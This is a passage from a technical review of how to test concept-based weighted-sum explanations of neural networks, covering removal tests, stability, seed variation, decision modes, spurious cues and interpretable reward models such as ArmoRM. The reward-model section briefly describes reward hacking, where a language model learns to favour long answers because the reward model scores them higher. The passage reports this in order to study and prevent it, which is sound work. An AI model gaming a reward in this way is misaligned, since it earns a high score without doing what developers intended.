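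Jethani and colleagues found another fault, which also applies to weighted sums. A jointly trained explainer can leave out a feature that only determines which other features matter. In their example, a blood test for heart damage may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better indicates the risk of death for a patient with chest pain. The explainer can list the scan and leave out the blood test. In artificial data with such a feature, L2X and INVASE selected it for only 24% to 62% of the inputs, while REAL-X selected it for all of them.

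A feature can affect the weights in a weighted sum without making a contribution of its own. For example, whether a bird is flying could determine the weights of its head and wing without "flying" appearing in the explanation. The swap test won't reveal such features. Finding them requires changing them in the input and checking whether the other concepts' weights change.

### Removing a concept from the sum

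Once a model passes the swap test, we can check whether each contribution has the right size. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola test self-explaining networks by setting one weight at a time to zero. They record how much the probability of the predicted class drops each time, then correlate these drops with each concept's relevance in the explanation.

For the raw output, this test checks only the final addition, so even model A would pass perfectly. A failure would point to a programming error.

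Even a correct sum can seem to fail if the test uses probabilities. Suppose the raw outputs are 3 for "bird" and 1 for "aeroplane", and the wing contributes 2 to each. Removing it leaves 1 and −1, and the probability of "bird" stays at 0.88. The wing contributes a lot to the raw output for "bird" but doesn't help to tell birds from aeroplanes. The test should therefore compare changes in a raw output with contributions to that output, or changes in probability with the difference between the contributions to the two classes.

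### Removing a concept from the network

A test of faithfulness has to change the explained network's input or internal representation, as Chen and colleagues did when they removed body parts from dogs. One can also edit the input, for instance by painting over the wing, and run the explained network again. If the sum is itself the predictor, this edit still tests more than setting a term to zero, because the model recomputes all its scores and weights.

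Suppose an edit lowers a concept's score by 2, and the concept's weight is 0.5. With the weights held fixed, the explanation predicts that the output will fall by 1. If the network's output and the sum recomputed with new weights both fall by 0.4, the sum matches the network's change, but the original weight overstates the edit's effect. A reviewer should report both comparisons, since only the one with fixed weights tests the explanation that the user saw. That comparison is a fair test of weights presented as slopes when the change is small. For weights presented as shares, the edit has to lower the concept's score to its zero point, and even a good explanation will mispredict the change in output when concepts act jointly.

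*FACE* (2025) tests whether an explanation ranks the concepts in the right order of importance, but not whether it correctly states how much each one matters. It removes concepts one at a time from the network's internal representation, starting with the most important, and records how quickly accuracy falls. It then adds them to a blank representation in the same order and records how quickly accuracy recovers. A steep fall and a quick recovery count as a pass. The same test with the concepts in random order is needed for comparison, because accuracy may collapse no matter which concepts are removed.

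Good average results can hide poor results for individual concepts. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) masks the regions of medical images that belong to a concept and measures how much a detector's response to that concept changes. This tests the concept scores rather than the weights. Faithfulness varied between concepts and between the two kinds of detector, one that outlines regions and one based on a vision-language model. The paper therefore recommends auditing each concept individually. The same advice should apply to weights, because in the test on dogs the errors for eyes were several times those for legs.

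### A benchmark with known concept changes

Removing a concept may leave an input unlike any the network was trained on. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid this by generating complete texts whose concepts they control. They write a causal model for each of three tasks (predicting violence against nurses at work, detecting a disease, and screening job applicants), including rules such as how education affects work experience. A language model turns a set of concept values into a text of 300 to 350 words. To change a concept, they set it to a new value, let the change spread through the causal model, and regenerate the text with the same fictional author and outline.

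The true effect is then the explained model's output on the new text minus its output on the old one. *Error distance* measures how far an explanation is from this effect, with 0 as a perfect result. *Order-faithfulness* is the share of comparisons between two concept changes in which the explanation puts their effects in the right order. Random ordering would score about 0.5. These are averages over five explained models:

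| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar text, using a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Find a text with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Let a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the internal representation (disease texts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The first two methods look for an existing text that has the changed concept but is otherwise similar, and compare the explained model's outputs on the two texts. Even the best method gets about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. Erasing the concept, which resembles the removal tests, does no better than chance. This is another reason not to treat one removal method as the truth.

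None of the methods uses a weight network, so the benchmark doesn't show how good weighted sums are. But anyone with concept detectors for these texts could use it to test one. The main difficulty is that Toker and colleagues measure total effects. In their model of job applications, gender affects an applicant's quality only through other concepts such as education and experience, so changing the gender can change those too. A weighted sum might correctly give gender a contribution of zero and education a large one. For a fair comparison, one would have to add up the changes in all the contributions, or generate texts in which only one concept changes.

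The choice of test can also reverse the ranking of methods. Rewriting texts with a language model beat searching for similar texts on an earlier benchmark, where people had edited short restaurant reviews, but did worse on the new one. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate human edits well, which doesn't necessarily make their edits faithful to the process that generated the data.

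*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares eight ways of measuring faithfulness and gives a more general reason for such conflicts. It argues that the word "faithfulness" leaves open several choices that affect the result. Anyone who calls an explanation faithful should therefore specify what they removed, what they replaced it with, and which numbers they compared. The result is more convincing if two removal methods agree, especially if one edits the input and the other edits the internal representation.

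A concept's contribution can be faithful even if the concept's name is misleading. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues present a classifier that traces each output exactly to its concepts, but they caution that this doesn't guarantee that people can interpret the concepts.

### Stability

An explanation that changes completely after an invisible change to a photograph is of little use, unless the network's reasons really did change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure stability by the largest value of

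‖alpha(x′) − alpha(x)‖ / ‖y(x′) − y(x)‖

over all inputs x′ within a small distance of x. Suppose the weights move from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.6) while the scores move from (3, 2) to (3.1, 2). The weights have moved by 0.14 and the scores by 0.1, so the ratio is 1.4. Lower is better, but no particular value marks a pass. One can compare the result with that of the same model trained without a smoothness penalty.

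Ratios can be compared only when the scores are on the same scale, because doubling all the scores and halving the weights divides the ratio by four without changing any contribution. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also compare their networks with methods such as LIME, for which they divide by the change in the raw input instead of the change in the scores. When a network learns its own concepts, the two ratios have different units. On the tables of ordinary features, the inputs serve as the concepts, so the comparison is sound, and self-explaining networks were much more stable than the other methods.

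Finding the largest ratio requires a search. For a weight network, gradients show which direction increases the ratio. For LIME, however, each attempt requires fitting a new explanation, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed only 40 attempts. A weak search makes a method look more stable than it is, so their results for LIME are probably too favourable. For inputs that can't change gradually, such as yes-or-no answers, they use the nearest examples in the dataset instead, which is easy to compute but misses the worst cases.

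### Attacks on the explanation

The ratio covers only the weights. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) attacked the concept scores. They trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on handwritten digits, then looked for changes of at most 0.3 to each pixel value that would bring an image's concept scores close to those of a different digit without changing the predicted digit.

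In their example, a 9 received nearly the same scores as a 2, and the network still classified it as a 9. To see whether this was typical, they compared distances between sets of concept scores. The attacks often succeeded, since an altered digit was usually closer to some digit of another class than an unchanged digit is to its nearest neighbour in its own class. A limit of 0.3 allows large changes, though, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The altered digits remain readable, but the changes are visible.

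The weights hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues had expected them to respond as if the image were a 2, and they leave the discrepancy for further study. Answer leakage may be the reason. The attacked image combines the weights of a 9 with nearly the scores of a 2, and the prediction follows the weights, as it does for model A in a swap test. Because the attack searches for images where this happens, it doesn't show how common leakage is in that network, but a swap test on ordinary digits would.

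Zheng and colleagues also attacked PrototypeDL, whose concept scores are distances to 15 learned example digits. Its weights are constants, so its stability ratio is zero. Before the attack, one image of a 2 was closest to an example of a 2, at a distance of 0.23. Afterwards it was closest to an example of a 0, at 0.94, though the network still predicted 2. Across the test set, the attacked digits were about as far from the examples of their own class as from those of the nearest wrong class.

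A reviewer should therefore measure the change in the contributions, which include both scores and weights, and divide it by the change in the input. If someone might benefit from a misleading explanation, the reviewer should search for the worst case with an attack like this one. Otherwise, it is probably more informative to test changes that occur in use, such as a slightly different crop or some camera noise.

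### When the network itself is unstable

A faithful explanation of an erratic network has to be erratic too, and it may need to change abruptly even where the network's output barely changes. For example, the function discussed earlier equals y_1 + 3 · y_2 when both values are at most 1, and 3 · y_1 + y_2 when both are above 1. Between (0.99, 0.99) and (1.01, 1.01), its output rises only from 3.96 to 4.04, but its slopes switch from (1, 3) to (3, 1). An explanation that gives slopes should change abruptly here, and a smoothness penalty would make it wrong.

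One can find the source of the instability by measuring the explained network directly at both inputs, either by computing its gradients or by removing the same concepts from each input. If the effect of removing the head falls from 2 to 0.5 along with the head's contribution, the instability is in the network, and the explanation has revealed something useful. If the effect stays at 2 while the contribution falls, the instability comes from the explanation. Removal is the better choice when the weights are meant as shares, because a concept's share may not jump when the gradient does.

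When the weighted sum of concept scores is the predictor, the unstable weights are by definition part of the network. They may still be arbitrary, since other weights would have given the same predictions. The smoothness penalty is then a reasonable remedy if it reduces accuracy only slightly, because it changes how the predictor works instead of hiding the instability.

### Retraining with other random seeds

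The initial parameter values and the order of the training data are random, and both depend on a number called the *seed*. If many sets of weights fit equally well, the seed may determine which one the training finds. Ji and colleagues warn that contributions learned without explicit constraints can be unstable and inconsistent. One can check for this by training the weight network several times with different seeds, keeping the explained network, the concept scores and the training data the same.

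Researchers often repeat training to show how much accuracy varies, as Debot and Marra did with three seeds. But equal accuracy can hide very different weights, so one has to compare the contributions for each input. Here is an invented result for one face, where the explained output is "male":

| Concept | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey hair | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Moustache | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
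| Goatee | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The contribution of grey hair is reproducible. The split between moustache and goatee varies between runs, but their combined contribution is between 0.9 and 1.1 each time, so it is more accurate to report them as one item, facial hair, with a range. A contribution that changes sign between seeds shouldn't be given as a reason for or against the prediction. Three runs give only a rough range, and five or ten would be better if training takes little compute.

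Weights can agree between seeds and still be wrong. A strong prior loss pulls every run towards the same rescaled gradients, including any errors in them. All the runs may also share a bias, such as assigning weight to too few concepts. Comparing seeds detects arbitrary weights, but only the removal tests can detect weights that are wrong in the same way each time.

Retraining a built-in sum produces a new predictor, which may in fact use the concepts differently. Keeping the concept encoder fixed and retraining only the weight network makes the runs easier to compare. If each run learns its own concepts, concept 3 in one run may correspond to concept 7 in another, and one has to match the concepts before comparing their weights.

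### Reporting the residual

Every explanation of an existing network should show the residual next to the contributions, in the same units. Suppose the output is 3.4, b is 0.1, and three concepts contribute 1.5, 0.8 and 0.2, which leaves a residual of 0.8. The residual equals the second contribution and is four times the third, so the third isn't worth discussing. Dividing each contribution by their total and reporting 60%, 32% and 8% of the output would hide the residual.

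For the whole collection, one should report the residual's variance as a share of the output's variance, using inputs that the weight network hasn't trained on. Reporting this share separately for groups of inputs also helps. If the residual is small in daylight and large at night, the explanation is usable only for daytime photographs, and the list may lack a concept that matters at night. A small residual is only a minimum requirement, because Model A has no residual and LIME fitted outputs almost perfectly with noise.

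Comparing runs with different seeds also helps to interpret a large residual. If the residual for one photograph is 0.8 in one run, −0.3 in the next and 0.1 in a third, poor fitting is the likely cause, and averaging the runs or training longer may help. If it is about 0.8 every time, the cause is something the runs have in common, which could be a missing concept, the prior loss, a limit on the signs of the weights, or a weight network that is too small. Adding concepts and relaxing the restrictions one at a time shows which of these is responsible, though each change requires another round of the swap and removal tests.

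In a built-in sum with an offset that varies with the input, the offset takes the residual's place in the explanation.

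## Comparing weights across inputs to find decision modes

Once the weights for single inputs have passed these tests, one can compare them across many inputs. A *decision mode* is a group of inputs for which the network relies on the concepts in a similar way, one that differs from how it uses them for other inputs. If some photographs have a large weight on the head and others on the wing, the network may have two ways of recognising birds. A person could then read two typical sets of weights instead of thousands of bar charts, and might notice that the network decides in a way nobody intended.

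### Why to group weights and not contributions

Explanations usually display contributions, so it seems natural to group those. But a contribution also depends on what is in the picture. In the example of the two birds, the wing contributes 0.1 for the standing bird and 1.5 for the flying one. Its score rises from 0.5 to 3 and its weight from 0.2 to 0.5. To divide the rise of 1.4 between them, multiply the change in each by the average of the other:

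part from the score = 0.35 · 2.5 = 0.875

part from the weight = 1.75 · 0.3 = 0.525

The two parts always add up to the whole change. Only the 0.525 is a change in how the network decides. The other 0.875 arises because the wing is easier to see. Using averages is a convention: the part from the score would be 0.5 with the standing bird's weight and 1.25 with the flying bird's, and 0.875 is halfway between them. For all three concepts, the split is:

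| Concept | Change in contribution | From the score | From the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | −1.2 | −0.45 | −0.75 |
| Torso | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Wing | 1.4 | 0.875 | 0.525 |
| Total | 0 | 0.425 | −0.425 |

Grouping inputs by contribution can separate inputs that have the same weights and combine inputs that have different ones. If the wing had a weight of 0.35 in every photograph, it would still contribute 0.175 for the standing bird and 1.05 for the flying one, so the two would fall into different groups. Conversely, a weight of 0.6 on a score of 1 and a weight of 0.2 on a score of 3 both contribute 0.6, which hides the difference in weights.

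Contributions are safe to compare when the inputs are identical, because none of the difference between them can then come from the scores. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, did this with networks that learned to play Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. They saved each network at 200 stages of training, gave every saved version the same frames, and divided its output among the pixels. The ball became important first and the paddle a little later. After 40 to 50 rounds of training, the pixels at the sides of the wall gained importance, as the networks learned to dig a tunnel there and send the ball behind the bricks. The frames never changed, so the shift had to come from the networks. Maps of the gradients didn't show it, so weights that represent slopes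 might miss such a mode.

Two inputs can have different weights even when the network follows the same rule for both. For example, if the output is the product of two concept scores, y_1 · y_2, and the weights divide the credit equally, the weights are y_2/2 and y_1/2, which differ between almost any two photographs. Gradual variation like this is weak evidence of separate decision modes. Clearly separated groups of weights are better evidence, especially if they persist among inputs with similar concept scores.

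### The procedure

1. Fit a sum with one fixed set of weights to the network's outputs. If the residual is hardly larger than with varying weights, there is probably little to find.
2. Collect the weights for many inputs that the weight network didn't train on, always for the same output. Leave out inputs with a large residual.
3. Put the weights on a common scale and normalise them.
4. Group the inputs by their normalised weights.
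5. Name each group by looking at its members.
6. Change a concept in the inputs and check whether the explained network responds differently in each group.

The third step multiplies each weight by the standard deviation of its concept's score, which gives how far a typical change in the concept moves the output. It then divides each input's list of weights by the list's Euclidean length, so that only the proportions count. If the three scores vary equally, the standing bird's weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.74, 0.62 and 0.25, and the flying bird's become 0.42, 0.57 and 0.71. The cosine between the two lists is 0.84, where 1 would mean identical proportions. Dividing by the sum of the weights works badly when their signs differ. For example, weights of 0.5 and −0.4 add up to 0.1 and would become 5 and −4. The original lengths are worth keeping too, because a network might rely on the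 same concepts in the same proportions but respond twice as strongly at night.

Many algorithms can group the inputs. Lapuschkin and colleagues use spectral clustering, which links each input to the inputs most similar to it and then looks for sets with few links between them. The number of groups is estimated by computing the eigenvalues of a matrix based on the links, sorting them from smallest to largest, and counting those before a large jump. Four inputs that form two unconnected pairs give eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2, which indicates two groups. Four inputs that all resemble each other equally give 0, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33, which indicates one group. Real data give less tidy values, but a large jump still suggests well-separated groups.

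Most clustering algorithms will split even a single cloud of points into two groups if they are set to find two. To check for this, one can run the same algorithm on artificial weights drawn from one normal distribution with the same averages and correlations as the real weights. If the artificial groups look just as distinct, the real groups are little evidence of separate decision modes.

When naming a group, it helps to look at random members as well as the most typical ones, because the typical ones can suggest a neat name that doesn't fit the rest. Facts that weren't used to form the groups, such as the time of day or place a photograph was taken, are especially useful. A name like "flying birds" is convincing if another person can use it to sort new photographs and mostly get the same groups.

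The last step needs edits that change the concept score by similar amounts in both groups. If an edit lowers the wing score by 0.5 in both, the weights predict that the output will fall by 0.1 for standing birds and 0.25 for flying ones. If the output instead falls by about 0.17 in both, the difference between the groups exists only in the explanation. Painting out the whole wing would lower the score by 0.5 in one group and 3 in the other, so the outputs would fall by different amounts even if the network weighed the wing equally. Dividing each fall in output by the change in score corrects for this. Shuffling the group labels many times and recomputing the difference between groups shows how large a difference could arise by chance.

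### Two patterns in Uganda

The best-documented example is a contextual explanation network by Al-Shedivat and colleagues that predicts whether clusters of households in Uganda are poor. The data cover 642 clusters, each with a set of satellite images and 65 variables from a survey of living standards. Because the dataset is small, the model uses a frozen image network, pretrained to predict how bright an area is at night. This network turns the images into 4,096 numbers, which a small weight network uses to choose a mixture of dictionary entries. The resulting weights apply to the survey answers.

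The dictionary has 32 entries in Al-Shedivat and colleagues' shorter paper and 16 in the longer one. Both papers report the same accuracies, so they probably describe one experiment. In both, the model sharply selects one of just two entries for each cluster. It mostly uses the first, M1, in areas the survey marks as urban and the second, M2, in rural ones. On a map, M1 is more frequent around the major cities. The two entries give quite different weights to the reliability of the water source and the proportion of houses with unburnt brick walls.

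The table gives accuracy and area under the ROC curve, both in per cent.

| Model | Input | Accuracy | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Images | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| Logistic regression | Survey | 75.7 | 82.2 |
| Plain network | Both | 77.4 | 78.7 |
| Mixture of experts | Both | 77.9 | 85.4 |
| Contextual explanation network | Both | 81.5 | 84.2 |

The gain of 5.8 points over fixed weights on the survey answers suggests that different weights suit different areas, though it isn't large for a dataset of this size. The longer paper mentions both a test set of 142 clusters and five-fold cross-validation. On 142 clusters, 5.8 points is about eight more correct answers. The mixture of experts also has the larger area under the curve.

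The match with urban and rural areas is good evidence that the groups are meaningful, because the weight network received only images, not the survey's urban or rural label. Al-Shedivat and colleagues add that M1 is common where the lights are bright at night. This is less surprising, because the image network had been trained to predict nighttime brightness, so its 4,096 numbers were bound to encode it well.

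A more serious doubt is that the choice of pattern may itself give away the label. Al-Shedivat and colleagues estimate the uncertainty about the label that remains once the pattern is known. They get 77% for M1 and 72% for M2, and regard these values as high enough to trust the explanations. If these mean 0.77 and 0.72 bits, about 78% of the clusters in the M1 group and 80% in the M2 group belong to the same class. Guessing the label from the pattern alone would then be right 78% to 80% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the whole model. (The larger class probably differs between the two groups, because otherwise a constant guess would do at least as well as every other model in the table.) On this reading, the survey answers add only a few percentage points of accuracy. Applying M1 to the answers from rural clusters and M2 to those from urban ones would show how much the answers matter.

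Neither paper reports retraining the model, so the case also doesn't show that the two patterns would reappear. About 500 training clusters had to determine 130 weights, and many of the survey answers probably overlap, so the weight on unburnt brick is less certain than the existence of two patterns. Changing a survey answer would automatically confirm the modes, because the weights depend only on the images and the prediction is the weighted sum of the answers. The modes therefore describe this model, and they don't establish that the causes of poverty differ between urban and rural areas or that another network trained on the same data would decide in the same two ways.

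### Similar explanations for different animals

Chen and colleagues write that different weights correspond to different "decision-making modes" of the explained network. Their example of standing and flying birds is hypothetical, and they don't group the weights from their experiments. But in the supplement to their earlier version, they report that different images had similar explanations because the networks used similar object parts to classify them.

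Chen and colleagues judged this from charts of the parts' contributions. Similar contributions make similar weights plausible but don't prove them, since a lower weight can offset a higher score. The charts also add up all the filters for each part, which hides any shift between two head filters. Chen and colleagues present heat maps from Grad-CAM as confirmation. Grad-CAM weights each filter by the average slope of the output with respect to the filter's responses. Their prior weights are the same quantity, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

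Still, a single mode wouldn't be surprising. Each network only had to tell one kind of animal from random images, and a head may be enough for that whether or not the animal is moving. If the weights really are alike, a sum with fixed weights should fit the outputs almost as well, and the explanation wouldn't need a weight network. Chen and colleagues don't make this comparison. Without it, their experiments neither support nor rule out the idea that these networks switch between modes.

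### False modes

The Uganda figures suggest that the most misleading false modes are those with one group per class. If the weights alone determine the prediction, all images the network classifies as "bird" share one set of weights and the remaining images share another. These groups are distinct and easy to name, but they only repeat the prediction. One should therefore look for groups among inputs with the same predicted class. If the model has separate weights for each class, one should also compare weights for the same output, because the weights for "bird" and "aeroplane" will differ anyway.

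Gradient guidance can also create groups. When a concept's score is so high that raising it further has no effect, its gradient is zero, even though the concept still matters. Weights that follow the gradients therefore put such inputs in a separate group, although the network applies the same rule to them as to the other inputs.

Grouping the prior weights alone, and then retraining the weight network with a much smaller prior loss, can help show whether the guidance produced the groups. If the groups appear in the prior weights and disappear with less guidance, they probably come from the prior. This isn't conclusive, because weights trained with little guidance can be arbitrary, so the test on the explained network is still needed to settle the question. Checking for the prior's effect matters most when the prior loss still has a large influence late in training.

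A dictionary can split gradual variation into separate groups. If the wing's weight really rises smoothly from 0.2 to 0.5 as the wing opens, a model that must choose between two entries will show two modes, and a model with four entries may show four. Something like this may have happened with the crested auklet in the work of De Santis and colleagues, where the weight of "brown underparts" varied continuously in one model and could take only two values in another.

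The number of experts in Ghosh and colleagues' method is similarly hard to interpret. For the same animal photographs, they used four experts to explain one network and six to explain another. This may reflect a real difference between the networks, but the method adds experts until they cover enough of the inputs, so the count also depends on how many inputs each expert must cover.

Training with several dictionary sizes helps separate the cases. A mode is more credible if it remains when the model has many more entries than it uses, as in Uganda. Even there, a penalty on the size of the weights pushed the model toward using fewer patterns, so it helps to vary the penalty too.

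Other groups disappear when the model is retrained. Many sets of weights fit equally well, so two models trained with different random seeds may produce identical outputs even though one uses different weights for indoor and outdoor photographs and the other uses the same weights for both.

Training the weight network with several seeds and grouping the weights from each run shows whether the groups depend on the seed. Two runs agree on a pair of inputs if both put the pair in the same group or both separate it. With two groups of equal size, unrelated groupings agree on half the pairs. If 90% of the inputs stay in the corresponding group, the runs agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the pairs. Subtracting the 50% expected by chance and dividing by the remaining 50% gives 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Inputs that change groups between runs shouldn't count as examples of either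 mode.

### Groups that expose spurious cues

Researchers have mostly grouped explanations for another purpose, to find *spurious cues*, which are features that accompany a label in the training data but have no real connection to it. Lapuschkin and colleagues call models that rely on them Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), computes a heat map for each image, shrinks the maps to a common size, and groups them with spectral clustering. The pixel values in each map add up to the model's output, so they are contributions, not weights.

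They applied it to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model. The two had nearly the same average precision on horses (81.6% and 80.5%), which measures how well a model ranks horse images above others. But the older model's heat maps fell into four groups. In one, the model responded to a horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the remaining two, it responded to a text tag naming the photograph's source, which appeared near the bottom edge of about 20% of the horse pictures.

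Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture, and the older model no longer recognised the horse. It also classified a sports car as a horse when they added the tag to the car's picture. Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's output for the horse picture. However, using SpRAy, they found that this network recognised aeroplanes partly by a different spurious cue, the plain blue padding at the edges of the images, which they had missed when inspecting heat maps by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

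The two groups for the tag differ only in whether the photograph is upright or wide. Both show the same cue in different places, so the four groups probably represent fewer than four ways of deciding. The extra group is a false mode that comes from grouping contributions by pixel.

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) uses concepts instead of pixels, which should remove this problem if one concept represents the tag wherever it appears. For each class, the method lists the relevance of every concept in each training image and fits a mixture of normal distributions to these lists. The user chooses the number of distributions beforehand, and each one gives a prototype, a typical way the network reaches that class. Relevance still combines how strongly a concept is present with how much the network relies on it, so a prototype can represent a kind of picture rather than a decision mode.

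Finding a cue is harder when few images lack it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on networks they had deliberately trained on misleading images. In the hardest versions of four datasets, the cue matched the class in 98% of 1,000 images, which left only 8 of the 400 training images in each class without the usual cue. Delzer and Bender tried different layers, numbers of eigenvalues and clustering algorithms, and inspected the groups by eye. Some groupings took extensive tuning, and SpRAy struggled with complex cues, such as a person's gender when the task was to recognise blond hair. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have found the same groups.

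One of their datasets also shows why a search for modes can miss a spurious cue altogether. Each image has a small square on a plain background, and the correct class depends on whether the square is dark or bright. In training, the brightness of the background almost always matched the class, and the network came to rely almost entirely on the background. On 1,600 test images, 400 for each combination of square and background, it was nearly always right when the background matched the class and nearly always wrong when it didn't, so its accuracy averaged about 50%.

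With the two brightnesses as concepts, a weighted sum for this network would have a large weight on the background and a weight near zero on the square in every image. The contributions would still form separate groups for dark and bright backgrounds, but the weights would form only one group. A network with a single mode can therefore still rely on the wrong concepts, so it is useful to check the mode's average weights and consider whether the network should rely on the concepts with large weights.

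## Prompt-dependent weights in reward models for language models

A *reward model* scores a language model's answers, and should give higher scores to the answers people prefer. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where someone has marked the better one. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the language model learns to write long answers, whether or not they are better. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Developers therefore want to know what a reward model rewards before they use it for training.

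Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on d, A's reward minus B's, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If d is 0.42, the probability is 60%.

### ArmoRM

The best-known reward model with input-dependent weights is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. Its concepts are 19 attributes of an answer, such as helpfulness, honesty, safety, verbosity and the readability of code. The weight network, which they call a gating layer, takes only the prompt as input. They consider fixed weights too rigid, because safety should count for a lot when a prompt could elicit a dangerous answer and for little when the user wants help with mathematics.

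Training has two stages:

1. Freeze an existing reward model based on Llama-3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Fit a linear regression from its internal features to ratings of answers from eight datasets. This gives the 19 attribute scores.
2. Freeze the regression too, and train the gate with the Bradley–Terry formula on ten datasets of answer pairs. The gate is a small network that ends in a softmax, so its 19 weights are positive and add up to 1.

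Some attributes overlap. In a post about the model, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain that they kept similar attributes separate because different judges had rated them by different rules. Helpfulness, for example, appears twice, once rated by human annotators and once by GPT-4. Keeping the two separate makes sense for training, but an explanation should add them together, as with other overlapping concepts.

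Most of the attribute scores also rise with verbosity, and positive weights can't cancel that. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score:

adjusted y_i = y_i − λ_i · y_verbosity

They choose λ_i so that the adjusted score has no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. Suppose two attributes have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and λ values of 0.5 and 0.25. The correction then gives verbosity a weight of −(0.6 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.25) = −0.4, although the gate never produces a negative weight. The correction works on average over the reference dataset, so the adjusted score may still favour long answers for some kinds of prompt.

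In one example from the post, the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful". After the correction, the largest weights are 0.199 for the complexity of code, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for following instructions. ArmoRM learned the code-complexity score from ratings of programming answers, so it is unclear what the score measures in a list of adjectives, and someone who trusted the attribute's name would misread this explanation.

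ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, an early benchmark that tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The reward model it started from scored 83.6, GPT-4 Turbo as a judge scored 84.2, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM improved most over its starting model on reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3) and difficult chats (from 65.1 to 76.8), but did slightly worse on ordinary chats. The comparison doesn't include a version with fixed weights, so the gain could come from the extra training data rather than the gate.

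### What both answers share

For two answers A and B to a prompt x, the difference in reward is

d = alpha_1(x) · (y_1(A) − y_1(B)) + … + alpha_n(x) · (y_n(A) − y_n(B))

The gate takes only the prompt as input, so the weights are the same for both answers. This avoids several problems that weighted sums have with images. The weights can't leak which answer wins. Shifting a score's zero point by c changes both answers' contributions by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. For any given prompt, the weights also stay fixed when the answer changes, so each weight is a true slope as well as a share factor.

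But for the same reason, the weights alone can't explain why one answer beat the other. Suppose a prompt gets weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.2 for safety and 0.1 for brevity, and the reward model compares two pairs of answers to it. Each difference below is the first answer's score minus the second's.

| | Weight | Pair 1: difference | Pair 1: contribution | Pair 2: difference | Pair 2: contribution |
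|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Safety | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Brevity | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 | −0.2 | −0.02 |
| Total | | | 0.42 | | 0.42 |

The first answer wins by 0.42 in both pairs. In pair 1, nearly all of its lead comes from safety, although helpfulness has the largest weight. In pair 2, the lead comes from helpfulness. Someone who saw only the weights would conclude that the lead came mostly from helpfulness in both pairs, and would be wrong about pair 1.

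### Contribution contrast

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, use the term *contribution contrast* for the weight times the difference in scores, and base their explanation method, CoCo, on it. Their reward model has the same form as ArmoRM but needs no attribute ratings. It adds 20 linear scorers, or experts, to a frozen reward model with three billion parameters, and a small router computes the experts' weights from the prompt. Training uses only pairs with a marked winner, so someone has to work out afterwards what each expert rewards.

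In an earlier paper, *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), most of the same researchers examined the prompts that gave each expert its largest weights. They found that with ordinary training, the experts receive almost equal weights for every prompt and behave much alike. The experts specialised when the researchers added penalties that favoured sparse weights, balanced use of the experts and differences between them. Raising the weight of an expert associated with an attribute shifted the model's preferences towards that attribute.

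The specialised experts were also easier to recombine. With 50 examples of a new preference, such as for humour or storytelling, adjusting only the router raised average accuracy by 25.8 percentage points, to 72.1%. The same procedure raised ArmoRM's average accuracy by 0.6 points, probably because its 19 attributes include nothing like humour or storytelling.

However, large weights show only which prompts an expert handles. One description reads "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", which doesn't reveal what kind of solution the expert prefers. CoCo therefore applies the penalties to the contributions. For each pair of answers, it takes the absolute contribution contrasts and divides them by their total. In pair 1 above, 0.07, 0.40 and 0.05 become shares of 13%, 77% and 10%. The training loss then has three additional terms:

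- The entropy of these shares, which is low when few experts decide a given pair.
- Minus the entropy of the shares averaged over a batch, which discourages the model from using the same few experts for everything.
- The average squared correlation between the experts' absolute contribution contrasts, which is low when different experts matter for different pairs.

To describe an expert, CoCo selects the ten validation pairs on which the expert has the largest absolute contribution contrasts, and a language model summarises what the answers favoured by the expert have in common. On Reddit data, one expert favours "blunt, sardonic humor" over polite replies, and another favours legal advice that cites statutes. On preference-700K, a more general dataset, three of the 20 experts share the same description, which is about following a required output format exactly.

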